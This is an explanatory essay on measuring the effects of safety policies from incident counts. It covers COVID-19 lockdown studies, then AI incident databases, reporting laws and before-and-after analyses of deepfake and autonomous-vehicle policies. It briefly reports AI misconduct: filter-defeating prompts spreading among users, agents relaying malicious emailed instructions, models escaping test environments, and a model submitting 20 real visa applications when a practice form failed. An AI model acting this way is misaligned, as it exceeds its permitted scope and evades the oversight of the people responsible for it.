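Difference-in-differences is designed for places that differ in a fixed way. If one city always has 50 more burglaries a month than another, comparing the changes in the two cities removes that difference. The method assumes that both cities would have changed by the same amount without the measure being studied. But in an epidemic, the number of new infections depends on how many people are already infected, so infections can change by very different amounts in two cities with identical habits.

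Suppose that infections double every week in both cities, and that the city with the earlier outbreak adopts a measure that does nothing.

| | When the measure starts | Three weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with the measure | 100 | 800 | +700 |
| City without it | 10 | 80 | +70 |

Difference-in-differences gives 700 − 70 = 630, so the useless measure seems to cause 630 infections. Using logarithms solves the problem here, because infections grew eightfold in both cities.

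But growth rates do not stay constant. Suppose the first city adopts the useless measure at 800 infections instead, just as its residents become frightened and growth slows. Over the next three weeks, its infections double to 1,600. In the second city, where few people are worried yet, infections grow eightfold again, from 80 to 640. In the logarithmic comparison, the measure now appears to have cut infections by 75%.

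Callaway and Li used a simulated epidemic to demonstrate the problem. They introduced a policy that had no effect, and the places that adopted it differed from the others only in tending to have their first cases earlier. A difference-in-differences analysis estimated that the policy reduced cases. *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives a similar warning about outbreaks that start at different times.

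Callaway and Li then turned to the real stay-at-home orders of spring 2020. They ran four common versions of the regression, using either the number of cases or its logarithm, with or without a separate time trend for each state. Without the state trends, the orders appeared to increase cases. With the trends and the logarithm of cases, they appeared to reduce cases substantially. With newer estimators, designed for effects that vary between places and over time, the orders appeared to increase cases in all four versions. A stay-at-home order could plausibly have little effect, but it is hard to see how it would increase cases.

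Researchers usually check such a comparison by testing whether the two groups were already diverging before the policy began. In the four common regressions, only one of 92 such tests showed a significant difference, even though the regressions' estimates of the effect contradicted one another. Very few cases occurred before the orders, so the tests were unlikely to detect a problem. An analyst who relied on them could have defended whichever regression gave the preferred answer.

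Callaway and Li instead recommend comparing places at the same stage of the epidemic, with similar numbers of current cases, tests and people. With this method, the estimated effects of the orders were small and not statistically significant. The method also passed a test that difference-in-differences sometimes failed, in which they estimated the effect of an imaginary order in states that never issued one. However, they had to drop 14 states, including New York and California, because no other states were similar enough. The result therefore does not cover some of the places where the orders may have mattered most.

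Comparing places at the same stage of their outbreaks still doesn't separate the effects of measures adopted together. Spain closed Madrid's schools on 13 March 2020 and banned public events on the 14th, the day the lockdown began, while Liverpool's schools stayed open. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus point out that even if the two outbreaks had been identical, comparing Madrid with Liverpool could not have shown how much the lockdown added to the effect of Spain's other measures.

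### Which AI harms spread

Some AI harms spread from one user or agent to the next. A user who discovers a prompt that defeats a filter can post it online, where others copy and improve it. An agent that reads a malicious instruction in an email may repeat it in its own emails to other agents. Agents that share code or notes can copy one another's mistakes. In these cases, this week's incidents help cause next week's, so a developer whose users have just discovered a prompt that defeats its filter is a poor comparison for one whose users have shared such a prompt for months.

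Other harms do not spread. A chatbot giving one patient the wrong dose, or a hiring tool unfairly rejecting an applicant, does not make the same error more likely elsewhere. For such harms, contagion does not confound difference-in-differences estimates, though other factors may.

A faulty model update can harm thousands of users on the same day, which can look like contagion even though the harm does not pass between them. An analyst should treat this as one shared event, because counting it as thousands of independent incidents would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

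Attackers may also switch targets when one developer improves its defences. Suppose a filter stops 12 incidents at one developer, but five of the attackers succeed at a competitor instead. A difference-in-differences estimate adds the competitor's rise of 5 to the first developer's fall of 12, giving 17 incidents prevented, although the total across both developers fell by only 7.

In an epidemic, travel between cities usually causes the opposite error. On 11 March 2020, about 3,000 football fans travelled from Spain to a match in Liverpool. A lockdown that keeps such fans at home prevents infections in both cities, so comparing the two cities underestimates its effect. An AI safeguard would similarly benefit competitors if it stopped a developer's agents from sending malicious instructions to other companies' agents.

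For harms that spread, researchers could compare developers with similar numbers of recent incidents and similar growth, but they would soon run out of comparisons. Callaway and Li began with 50 states and could not match the largest ones, and there are far fewer large AI developers than states.

### A hundred thousand models

When a result depends on the choice of model, researchers can run every reasonable version and report all the results, which is called a *multiverse analysis*. Bendavid and Patel (2024) did this in *Epidemic outcomes following government responses to COVID-19*, using daily data from 181 countries in 2020 and 2021. They ran 99,736 models covering 16 government responses, such as school closures, and four outcomes: recorded cases, estimated infections, COVID-19 deaths and deaths from all causes above the normal level.

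In 42% of the models, outcomes improved after governments tightened their response. Neither benefit nor harm had a clear majority, even when the analysis was restricted to one outcome, such as cases. Fourteen associations had P values below 10⁻³⁰, which practically rules out chance, but five of these pointed to benefit and nine to harm. Bendavid and Patel conclude that strong claims about the effects of government responses may lack empirical support. They write in *100,000 models show that not much was learned* that they had been optimistic about finding some consistently helpful policies. For instance, they had expected stay-at-home measures in the spring of 2020 to prevent more deaths than later ones.

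The exercise is good evidence that regressions on national data do not give a consistent answer. A researcher who reported only one of these models could have found support for either side, perhaps without realising how much the result depended on the choice of model. Any single regression of this kind is therefore weak evidence, whichever way it points.

The 42% is much less informative about whether the measures worked, because it is compatible with both effective and ineffective measures. If the measures had no effect and nothing confounded the comparisons, about half of the models would show a benefit by chance. If the measures worked but governments tightened them as outbreaks grew, many models would wrongly show harm, and the share showing a benefit could easily fall below half.

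Counting models also gives bad models the same weight as good ones. A model in which closing schools reduces deaths the same day counts as much as one that allows several weeks for the effect. And, as with the rankings of measures, adding more versions does not help if they all omit the same confounder.

For example, suppose a filter prevents 25% of incidents, but developers install it when they release AI models that would otherwise cause 50% more. Incidents then rise by 12.5%, since 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. An analyst might run 990 statistical models that ignore the new AI models' capabilities and 10 that account for them correctly. Only those 10, or 1%, would correctly show that the filter helps. The other 990 could also have tiny P values, because more data make a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

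Researchers could first discard the models that fail to recover a known effect from simulated epidemics. The simulations would need to include frightened citizens and governments that respond to rising cases, or the wrong models would pass.

### How good the studies were

Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, checked the design of 36 peer-reviewed studies published by late November 2020. Most concerned stay-at-home orders. The reviewers set aside nine for only comparing outcomes before and after a policy, or comparing places at a single time. Three reviewers assessed each of the other 27.

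| Check | Studies that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Graphs show the outcome over time | 20 |
| The delay before the policy takes effect is reasonable | 19 |
| The assumed shape of the trend suits an epidemic | 5 |
| No other uncontrolled change could explain the result | 3 |
| All four checks | 1 |
| Design appropriate overall, in the reviewers' judgement | 4 |

These were minimum standards, and a study could pass them and still have poor data or faulty statistics. But the overall verdicts were partly subjective. Individual reviewers initially approved 45% of the designs they rated, and after discussion the group usually adopted the harshest of the three ratings. A different panel might have passed more studies, but it would probably have found the same main weakness, because for nearly every study the reviewers noted that other policies introduced at the same time could have affected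 the result.

A larger review, *The methodologies to assess the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19* (Banholzer, Lison and colleagues, 2022), found similar gaps in 285 analyses from 248 studies. Only 16% used differences both over time and between places, while 44% followed a single place over time. In 76%, the researchers did not test whether the estimated effect changed under different assumptions. More than half used causal language without explicitly claiming to estimate a causal effect. Banholzer and colleagues advise reading the results as associations and combining them with other kinds of evidence, such as laboratory tests of masks and surveys of how many people wear them.

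More time did not solve the problem. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues, 2025) found 97 studies available by January 2024, 85 of which were modelling studies. The review sorted the measures into 20 categories and rated the certainty of the evidence for each.

The evidence reached moderate certainty only for letting contacts of a case take daily tests instead of isolating, which was also the only category with high-quality randomised trials. Those trials compared testing with isolation, so they could show that one may replace the other but not how many infections either prevents. Low-certainty evidence suggested that lockdown and measures in schools were protective. Of the 22 lockdown studies, 21 were modelling studies. The evidence was very weak for 11 other categories and inconclusive for six, including physical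 distancing and contact tracing.

Ashcroft and colleagues recommend preparing study plans and obtaining ethical approval before the next emergency, so that evaluation can start when the measures do. A regulator could likewise decide which data to collect before an AI rule takes effect, because it cannot later recover the incident rate for months when nobody recorded it.

### What survived

Haber and colleagues point out that weak evidence that a measure worked is not evidence that it failed, and that studies of the harms of COVID-19 policies probably have the same weaknesses. They expect better evidence on bundles of measures, and also on the lifting of measures, when fewer other things tend to change at once. Ashcroft and colleagues likewise warn that their poor ratings for single measures do not mean that the British packages were ineffective.

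Estimates for combined measures are more consistent in direction but still vary widely in size. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* (Faherty, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 61 studies of China, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Single or mild measures reduced R by about 10% to 50%, and lockdowns by 40% to 90%. One study of Milan found reductions of 17%, 25% and 45% as the set of restrictions became stricter.

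Many of these figures include the effect of voluntary caution, because the studies compare a lockdown with a time when people were behaving normally. Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea, which kept infections low for long periods, provide better evidence that governments contributed. But Lim, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes* that deaths per person varied more than a hundredfold between countries in the first two years, although most had adopted similar measures. The strictness of policy, national income and the age of the population explained only a small part of the difference. Lim and colleagues instead model how strongly each society reacts when it perceives more danger.

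A health minister could therefore reasonably expect a strict set of measures, together with public caution, to reduce transmission substantially. The studies were much less useful for deciding which measure to lift first.

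## What AI incident records measure

Researchers who studied COVID-19 could check recorded cases against deaths and blood surveys. A researcher who studies AI safety measures often has only a count of recorded incidents, and that count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = usage × harm per use × reporting rate.

Usage is the number of sessions, miles or other units in which an incident could have occurred. Harm per use is the number of incidents per unit, which a safety measure should reduce. The reporting rate is the share of incidents that reach a database or regulator.

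Suppose a developer's users hold 10 million sessions a quarter, with 100 incidents per million sessions, and 20% of incidents are recorded. The recorded count is 10 × 100 × 0.2 = 200. In the next quarter, a new safeguard cuts incidents per session by 30%, while a new legal reporting duty raises the share recorded to 60%. The recorded count is now 10 × 70 × 0.6 = 420. It has risen 2.1-fold, although the actual number of incidents fell from 1,000 to 700. If usage had also doubled, the recorded count would have reached 840.

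On a log scale, the changes in usage, reporting rate and harm per use add up to the change in the incident count. The count alone can't separate them, just as joint adoption of two measures shows only the sum of their effects. Outside evidence about usage and reporting can narrow the answer. For example, auditors might find that the reporting rate was between 10% and 30% before the reporting duty and between 50% and 70% after it, a rise of between 1.7-fold and 7-fold. If the count rose 2.1-fold and usage stayed the same, harm per use could have changed by anything from a 70% fall to a 26% rise.

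Some safeguards themselves change the reporting rate. Monitoring AI agents also uncovers incidents that nobody would otherwise have noticed. If monitoring prevents a fifth of incidents but doubles the share that the developer detects, the recorded count rises by 60%.

### Where the records come from

Members of the public submit news stories and other accounts to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue. Editors decide which reports qualify and group those about the same event into one incident. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The AIID's definition of an incident includes alleged harm and near harm, so some entries may describe events that did not happen as claimed.

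The count also depends on who submits incidents and which ones the editors accept. Wei and Heim (2026) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the top contributors come from civil society rather than AI companies. The database's founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that its editors still constantly refine their criteria after eight years. Counts from 2022 and 2026 may therefore reflect different criteria.

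The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, uses software to find and classify media reports of incidents. It doesn't depend on volunteers, but it can still find only incidents that journalists have covered. Coverage can also lead to more coverage. Abraham and colleagues recount that in 2026 an informal AIID blog post on deepfake fraud led, four days later, to a Guardian headline about what a "study" had found. Such a headline can prompt other journalists to look for similar cases, which then enter the databases.

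Companies file mandatory reports themselves. In November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. New York and Illinois have since joined them, according to AEI. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports from developers and the public through a confidential portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 requires the office to produce anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027.

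The published figures are hard to compare. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported on the companies' own investigations. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers a disclosure by one company. In November, the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities elsewhere.

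The gap between six and tens of thousands probably reflects what each source counts more than how dangerous the models are. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. A database could count this as 20 incidents or as one. It could also leave the case out, because the department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

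### Media records against mandatory ones

Autonomous vehicles in California offer a rare chance to test a media-based record. Every company that tests them on public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total miles each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper counts 85 months, although those dates span 74.)

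The AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so one explained about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant, so late reporting does not explain the mismatch.

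The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of incidents. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. An algorithm that detects abrupt changes found five in the collision reports, only two of which also appeared in the AIID. McGregor is one of the paper's authors.

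The poor result is partly due to small numbers. Suppose collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each has the same 6% chance of reaching the database. Even with this constant reporting rate, the correlation between the monthly counts would be only about 0.37. The observed correlation is lower still. The two sources also cover different events, because the AIID includes crashes outside California and journalists prefer to cover serious crashes rather than minor ones. The test is good evidence against using the AIID to track the total number of collisions. It is much weaker evidence against using it to track deaths, which a media-based record might capture almost completely.

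Adjusting for mileage can also change the apparent trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. That fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.065 a month to a rise of about 0.019, so the cars may not have become safer.

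Few AI products have a measure of use as good as miles driven. As a stand-in for deepfake use, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users had given eight software projects on the website GitHub. They halved each star's weight every 24 months. After they adjusted for stars and Google searches, the estimated risk jumped in March 2022, although the raw incident count surged only in 2023. They then used the adjusted series to test particular policies. The jump also appeared with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, but every version relied on stars, which do not show how often anyone used the software.

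Incident records drawn from media reports are more useful to read individually than to count. The researchers used individual AIID entries to identify when Waymo's cars appeared in California, when its rival Cruise expanded there and when Cruise withdrew. They already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test, but an analyst could use the same method to find when usage of a developer's systems changed abruptly.

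### Estimating the reporting rate

Other industries have estimated their reporting rates. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7%.

When two sources overlap, an analyst can estimate how many incidents are in neither. Suppose a developer's logs contain 60 incidents and its users report 40, of which 24 are also in the logs. The logs therefore contain 60% of the incidents users reported. If the logs also contain 60% of all incidents, the total is 100. The two sources together contain 76, so another 24 went unrecorded.

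This calculation assumes that an incident in one source is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. But a dramatic failure will probably trigger both an alert and a complaint, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Still, doing the calculation before and after a new reporting duty takes effect would give some idea of how much the reporting rate had changed.

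A developer's own monitors don't record every incident either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

### What the reporting duties cover

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report every "critical safety incident", and AGORA's copy of the law lists four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
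- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

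All but the fourth kind require actual harm. New York copied the definition. The EU's term, "serious incident", covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. New York's deadline in the table comes from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

| Record or law | How cases arrive | Near misses | Deadline |
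|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions, which editors select | Included | None |
| OECD definition of an incident | Automated search of media reports | Excluded | None |
| California SB 53 | Developers must report; the public may | Only some cases of deception | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers must report | As in California | 72 hours |
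| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report | Excluded | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

California officials said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. A researcher comparing official records could therefore find the incident in the EU's records but not in those of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

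Definitions can also change which safeguard looks better. Suppose an AI agent causes harm 10 times per million sessions and nearly does so 90 times. One regulator counts only harm and records 10 incidents. Another also counts near misses and records 100, although the agent is equally safe in both places. Now compare two safeguards:

| | Harm | Near misses | Fall in harm alone | Fall in harm and near misses |
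|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10 | 90 | | |
| Stops 8 of the 10 harmful failures at the last moment | 2 | 98 | 80% | 0% |
| Halves failures of every kind | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% |

The first regulator would prefer the last-moment safeguard, and the second would conclude that it has no effect. Percentage changes in the two places are comparable only if a safeguard reduces harm and near misses by the same proportion.

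Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and show how systems fail. GovAI recommends requiring developers to report them, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. The experts who advised California's governor also want to expand incident reporting. If the state does so, its incident count will probably jump on the day the new definition takes effect. Analysts could continue the old series alongside the new one if each report that would have qualified under the old definition were marked.

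Political pressure can raise the reporting rate without any change in the law. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and other work. If recorded incidents rise in late 2026, some of the increase may come from this pressure.

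### When people search harder

How hard people search for problems can affect how many they record. Suppose researchers record 50,000 software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in one year and 100,000 in the next, after they begin using AI tools that search code faster. New code may have added some flaws, but software is unlikely to have become twice as unsafe in a year.

Suppose also that attackers exploit 1% of the recorded flaws in both years. The number of exploited flaws has then doubled too, from 500 to 1,000, even though the share is steady. If the extra searching had found only flaws that no attacker would use, the share would have halved. One explanation for the steady share is that AI finds flaws about as useful to attackers as those people found before. Another is that security firms have become better at detecting attacks, in which case the reporting rate for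 exploitation rose as well.

AI incident records could mislead when the effort put into finding incidents changes. If a developer doubles the staff who look for incidents, the count may double while the proportion of severe cases stays the same. The number of recorded severe cases would then double too, and the records alone would not show whether severe harm rose or the developer merely found more of it. Deaths and large financial losses are harder to overlook than minor errors, so analysts should examine them separately.

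### The minimum record

To compare safety measures, an analyst needs at least six pieces of information.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Date of the event | Placing the incident before or after a measure began |
| Developer | Comparing adopters with non-adopters |
| Model version | Distinguishing a safeguard's effect from that of a new model |
| Safeguards active | Knowing whether the filter was running in that session |
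| Severity | Checking whether a rise consists mainly of minor cases |
| Usage denominator | Turning the count into a rate |

Incidents can be reported long after they happen. For autonomous vehicles in the AIID, the average delay was 170 days. With that delay, an incident in mid-December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, would enter the database in June 2026 and could seem to have happened under the law. Counting incidents by event date fixes this but leaves recent months incomplete. If only 60% of incidents reach the record within three months, a quarter with 40 incidents will at first show 24. This delay alone could explain the fall from 40 to 24 in the earlier examples, and analysts would wrongly credit the newest safeguard. They can correct for late reports if they know how long past reports took and the delays have not changed.

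A list of the safeguards active in each incident is useful only with the same information about ordinary usage. If a filter was on in 80% of incidents and 90% of all sessions, the incident rate with the filter was 56% lower than the rate without it. The 80% figure alone could suggest that the filter had failed. The lower rate is still only an association, because users without the filter may differ in other ways.

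The choice of usage denominator, such as sessions or actions, can reverse a result. Suppose incidents rise from 24 to 48 per 100,000 sessions, while the average session grows from 10 agent actions to 40. Incidents per million actions then fall from 24 to 12. Developers should report both sessions and actions, because a customer who wants to know the risk of handing over a whole task needs the rate per session, while an engineer testing a safeguard that checks every action needs the rate per action.

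SB 53 specifies four items for California's official incident form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reasons may indicate severity, but the law does not require the model version, the active safeguards or usage figures. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's templates ask for software versions and for start, end and detection dates, but do not define those dates. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still needs to make sure the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

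### Confidentiality and legal exposure

Companies have reasons to keep these records short. McGregor explains that a written account of a harm may become evidence in a lawsuit, so the firms that best understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar suits were pending. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. Legal caution probably has the most effect on records of serious incidents, which matter most to a study of safety measures.

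SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but its yearly report will contain only anonymous totals, so outside researchers will be unable to connect incidents with developers, models or safeguards. A state agency with access to the full reports could analyze them and publish only the estimates, as statistical offices do with tax records.

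To encourage candour, American aviation has a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for such systems. It suits learning from individual failures better than measuring the effect of a policy, because readers cannot tell which anonymous reports came from companies that had adopted a measure, and people may report more as they come to trust the system. Replacing each developer's name with a permanent code would help, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a code referred to.

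An analyst can estimate how a rate changed without some of the confidential details. The estimate requires only the proportional change in usage, so a developer could report usage as an index, such as 100 in one quarter and 130 in the next, without revealing how many customers it has. The analyst also doesn't need the text of conversations. Leaving it out reduces the risk to users' privacy, because attackers can sometimes identify people even in data that a company has stripped of names, as Sidhu and colleagues warn.

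GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Broad protection could deprive injured people of evidence, but a narrower rule could keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to both sides. Whatever the protection covers, it should not begin on the same day as a new safety rule. Starting the reporting duty and its protections a year before the rule would give the reporting rate time to settle.

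## Before-and-after studies of AI policies

The simplest way to evaluate a policy from incident records is to compare the average number of incidents before and after it. This before-and-after design uses the earlier average as the counterfactual, which is correct only if nothing else that affects incidents changed at the same time.

Some before-and-after studies compare later results with a projection of the earlier trend instead of the earlier average. In June 2023, OpenAI made ChatGPT harder to jailbreak. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) compares the number of jailbreak prompts after that change with a projection of their earlier rise. This assumes that the rise would have continued without the change. New activities seldom keep growing at their early pace, so such a projection can easily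 exaggerate what a policy prevented.

Hardly anyone has applied even these simple designs to AI incidents. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues surveyed AI incident analysis and called the field nascent. They describe studies that reconstruct single incidents or look for patterns across many, but mention no estimate of a policy's effect. Among the few researchers who have used these designs, Abraham and colleagues examined the most policies. They tested 22 events against records of deepfake incidents and 17 against records of autonomous vehicle incidents.

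### A large fall within two weeks

A before-and-after comparison is most convincing when the change is large and fast. In December 2025, users of the social network X increasingly asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, reports that 53% of 20,000 sampled images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

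Chance could not plausibly explain such a fall. The outcome was also a share of images, so it did not depend on press coverage or the number of images users requested. Something that happened in those two weeks almost certainly reduced the share.

It is harder to say what changed the mix of images, because several things happened within a week. On 9 January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. On 15 January, it announced that it had taken measures to stop Grok from creating intimate images of people on X. Between those dates, the British regulator opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If they request different images from other users, the restriction alone could have changed the mix.

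A daily count might have separated these explanations. A sudden fall on 9 January would suggest the restriction was responsible, while a fall a few days later would suggest a new filter. The fall on X may overstate the total reduction, because Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit images.

### Twenty-two policies and very few deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues gave each month from March 2017 to September 2025 a risk score, expressed in standard deviations. The score compares the logarithm of the number of recorded deepfake incidents with the logarithm of the number that a statistical model predicted from GitHub stars (the stand-in for deepfake use), Google searches and a trend over time.

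They then compared the average score in the three months before each of 22 events with the average in the three months after. The events included state laws, platform policies and international declarations. They used t-tests, which compare the difference between two averages with the variation within each group, and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. The table shows the results they published for individual events.

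| Event | Date | Change in risk score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection challenge | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California's AB 730 takes effect | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by governments on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
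| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that platforms can suppress deepfakes and that international frameworks cannot reach the anonymous people who make them. The data support this only weakly, but it is plausible because TikTok controls what appears on its platform, while nobody controls software that users have copied thousands of times.

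The main problem is that there were so few incidents. The database held about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month until June 2020 and 0.3 a month from then until September 2021. At those rates, the six months around TikTok's update would contain one or two incidents on average. If incidents occur at random at 0.3 a month, there is a 41% chance of having none in a given three-month period. A fall of 1.78 standard deviations could therefore mean that one or two incidents happened before August and none soon afterwards.

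The p-value of 0.002 comes from only six monthly scores, three before the update and three after. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if the three highest scores all came before the update, chance alone would produce a split that extreme one time in 20, or one time in ten if a rise would also have counted. The t-test gives a much smaller figure because it assumes that the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, which is a poor description of a series in which most months have no incidents. Months without incidents tend to have similar scores, which can make the natural variation look smaller than it is.

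The timing also casts doubt on the TikTok explanation. When the researchers divided the series into five periods, the low-risk period, which they labelled "COVID-era suppression", began in July 2020, a month before TikTok's update. The COVID explanation is no better tested than the TikTok one, but it means the fall has at least two possible causes. TikTok is only one of many places where deepfakes circulate, so its policy would have to be remarkably effective to cause such a large fall in the total.

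Facebook's detection challenge seems to have had the opposite effect, and the researchers suggest that it may have led people to discover more ways of making deepfakes. A simpler explanation is that the three months before it were unusually quiet, with an average score of −1.42, and a few incidents followed. The three months after December 2019 also share two months with the three after January 2020, when California's law took effect and Facebook banned many deepfakes, so largely the same incidents determine all three estimates. In autumn 2023, an American executive order and a G7 code of conduct appeared on the same day and the Bletchley Declaration followed two days later, so monthly data cannot separate their effects.

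Adjusting for GitHub stars can also reverse the apparent result. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, up from 6.7 a month in the previous two years. But the average risk score fell from +0.69 to +0.05 because the number of stars had grown so much. The EU's first bans on certain uses of AI took effect on 2 February 2025, so an analyst comparing the two periods could credit the bans with a large reduction in risk even though monthly incidents nearly doubled. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the risk per use really fell or the stars grew faster than the incidents.

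### What the null results mean

The results for the Bletchley Declaration and the EU AI Act are weak evidence that either failed, because neither had much chance of reducing deepfakes within three months. The declaration imposed no legal duties, and the Act's first bans began six months after it entered into force.

The tests could also miss large effects. Suppose the monthly scores normally have a standard deviation of 0.5. With three months on each side of the policy, a change would have to exceed about 1.1 to reach the usual 5% threshold, even before the correction for multiple tests. A policy that reduced the score by 0.8 would usually show no significant effect.

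To look for combined effects, the researchers also grouped policies into four "waves" and compared six months before and after each.

| Wave | Date | Change in risk score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early laws and platform bans | January 2020 | +1.00 | 0.007 |
| Technical standards and the proposal for the EU AI Act | January 2022 | +1.12 | 0.007 |
| Global AI governance | October 2023 | +0.26 | 0.377 |
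| Platform labelling | March 2024 | −0.16 | 0.378 |

Deepfakes got worse after the first two waves, but Abraham and colleagues attribute the increases to a rise in risk that was already under way rather than to the policies. They link the jump in March 2022 to the release of better deepfake software. Any event in January 2022, even one unrelated to AI, would have seemed to cause an increase. The EU AI Act was proposed in April 2021, before both of the periods compared for its wave.

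Grouping policies can give a better estimate of their combined effect, but only if they start at about the same time. The results for the waves also weaken the case for platform policies. Risk rose after the wave that included Facebook's ban, and the labelling wave, which was mainly platform policies, had no clear effect.

The researchers warn that governments and companies do not choose the dates at random, and that other events or trends may fall within the same months. They call the results "descriptive evidence" of whether risk changed around each event. But they also write that TikTok's policy "did work", which is a stronger claim than their caveats justify.

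### Crashes, suspensions and parked cars

Abraham and colleagues compared autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database during the six months before and after each of 17 events. The events were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three new deployments. None had a statistically significant effect. Incidents fell after three of the eight events that the researchers expected to reduce them, and rose after four. Incidents rose after three of the nine events that they expected to increase them, and fell after four. Random changes could easily have produced this pattern.

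Dates alone are not enough to separate the effects of events that happen close together. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a person in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended its testing within nine days. Because the data are monthly, the two events have the same before and after periods, so each appears to have reduced risk by 0.68 standard deviations. The suspension may well have prevented incidents, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the fatal crash made the cars safer.

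The clearest change came after Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in California, suspended its operations in October 2023. One of its cars had dragged a pedestrian for 20 feet that month. In California's mandatory reports, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to near zero. An algorithm that detects abrupt changes found one at the date of the suspension, although it was not given the date. In the AI Incident Database, however, risk seemed to rise by 0.37 standard deviations, because press coverage spiked after the suspension.

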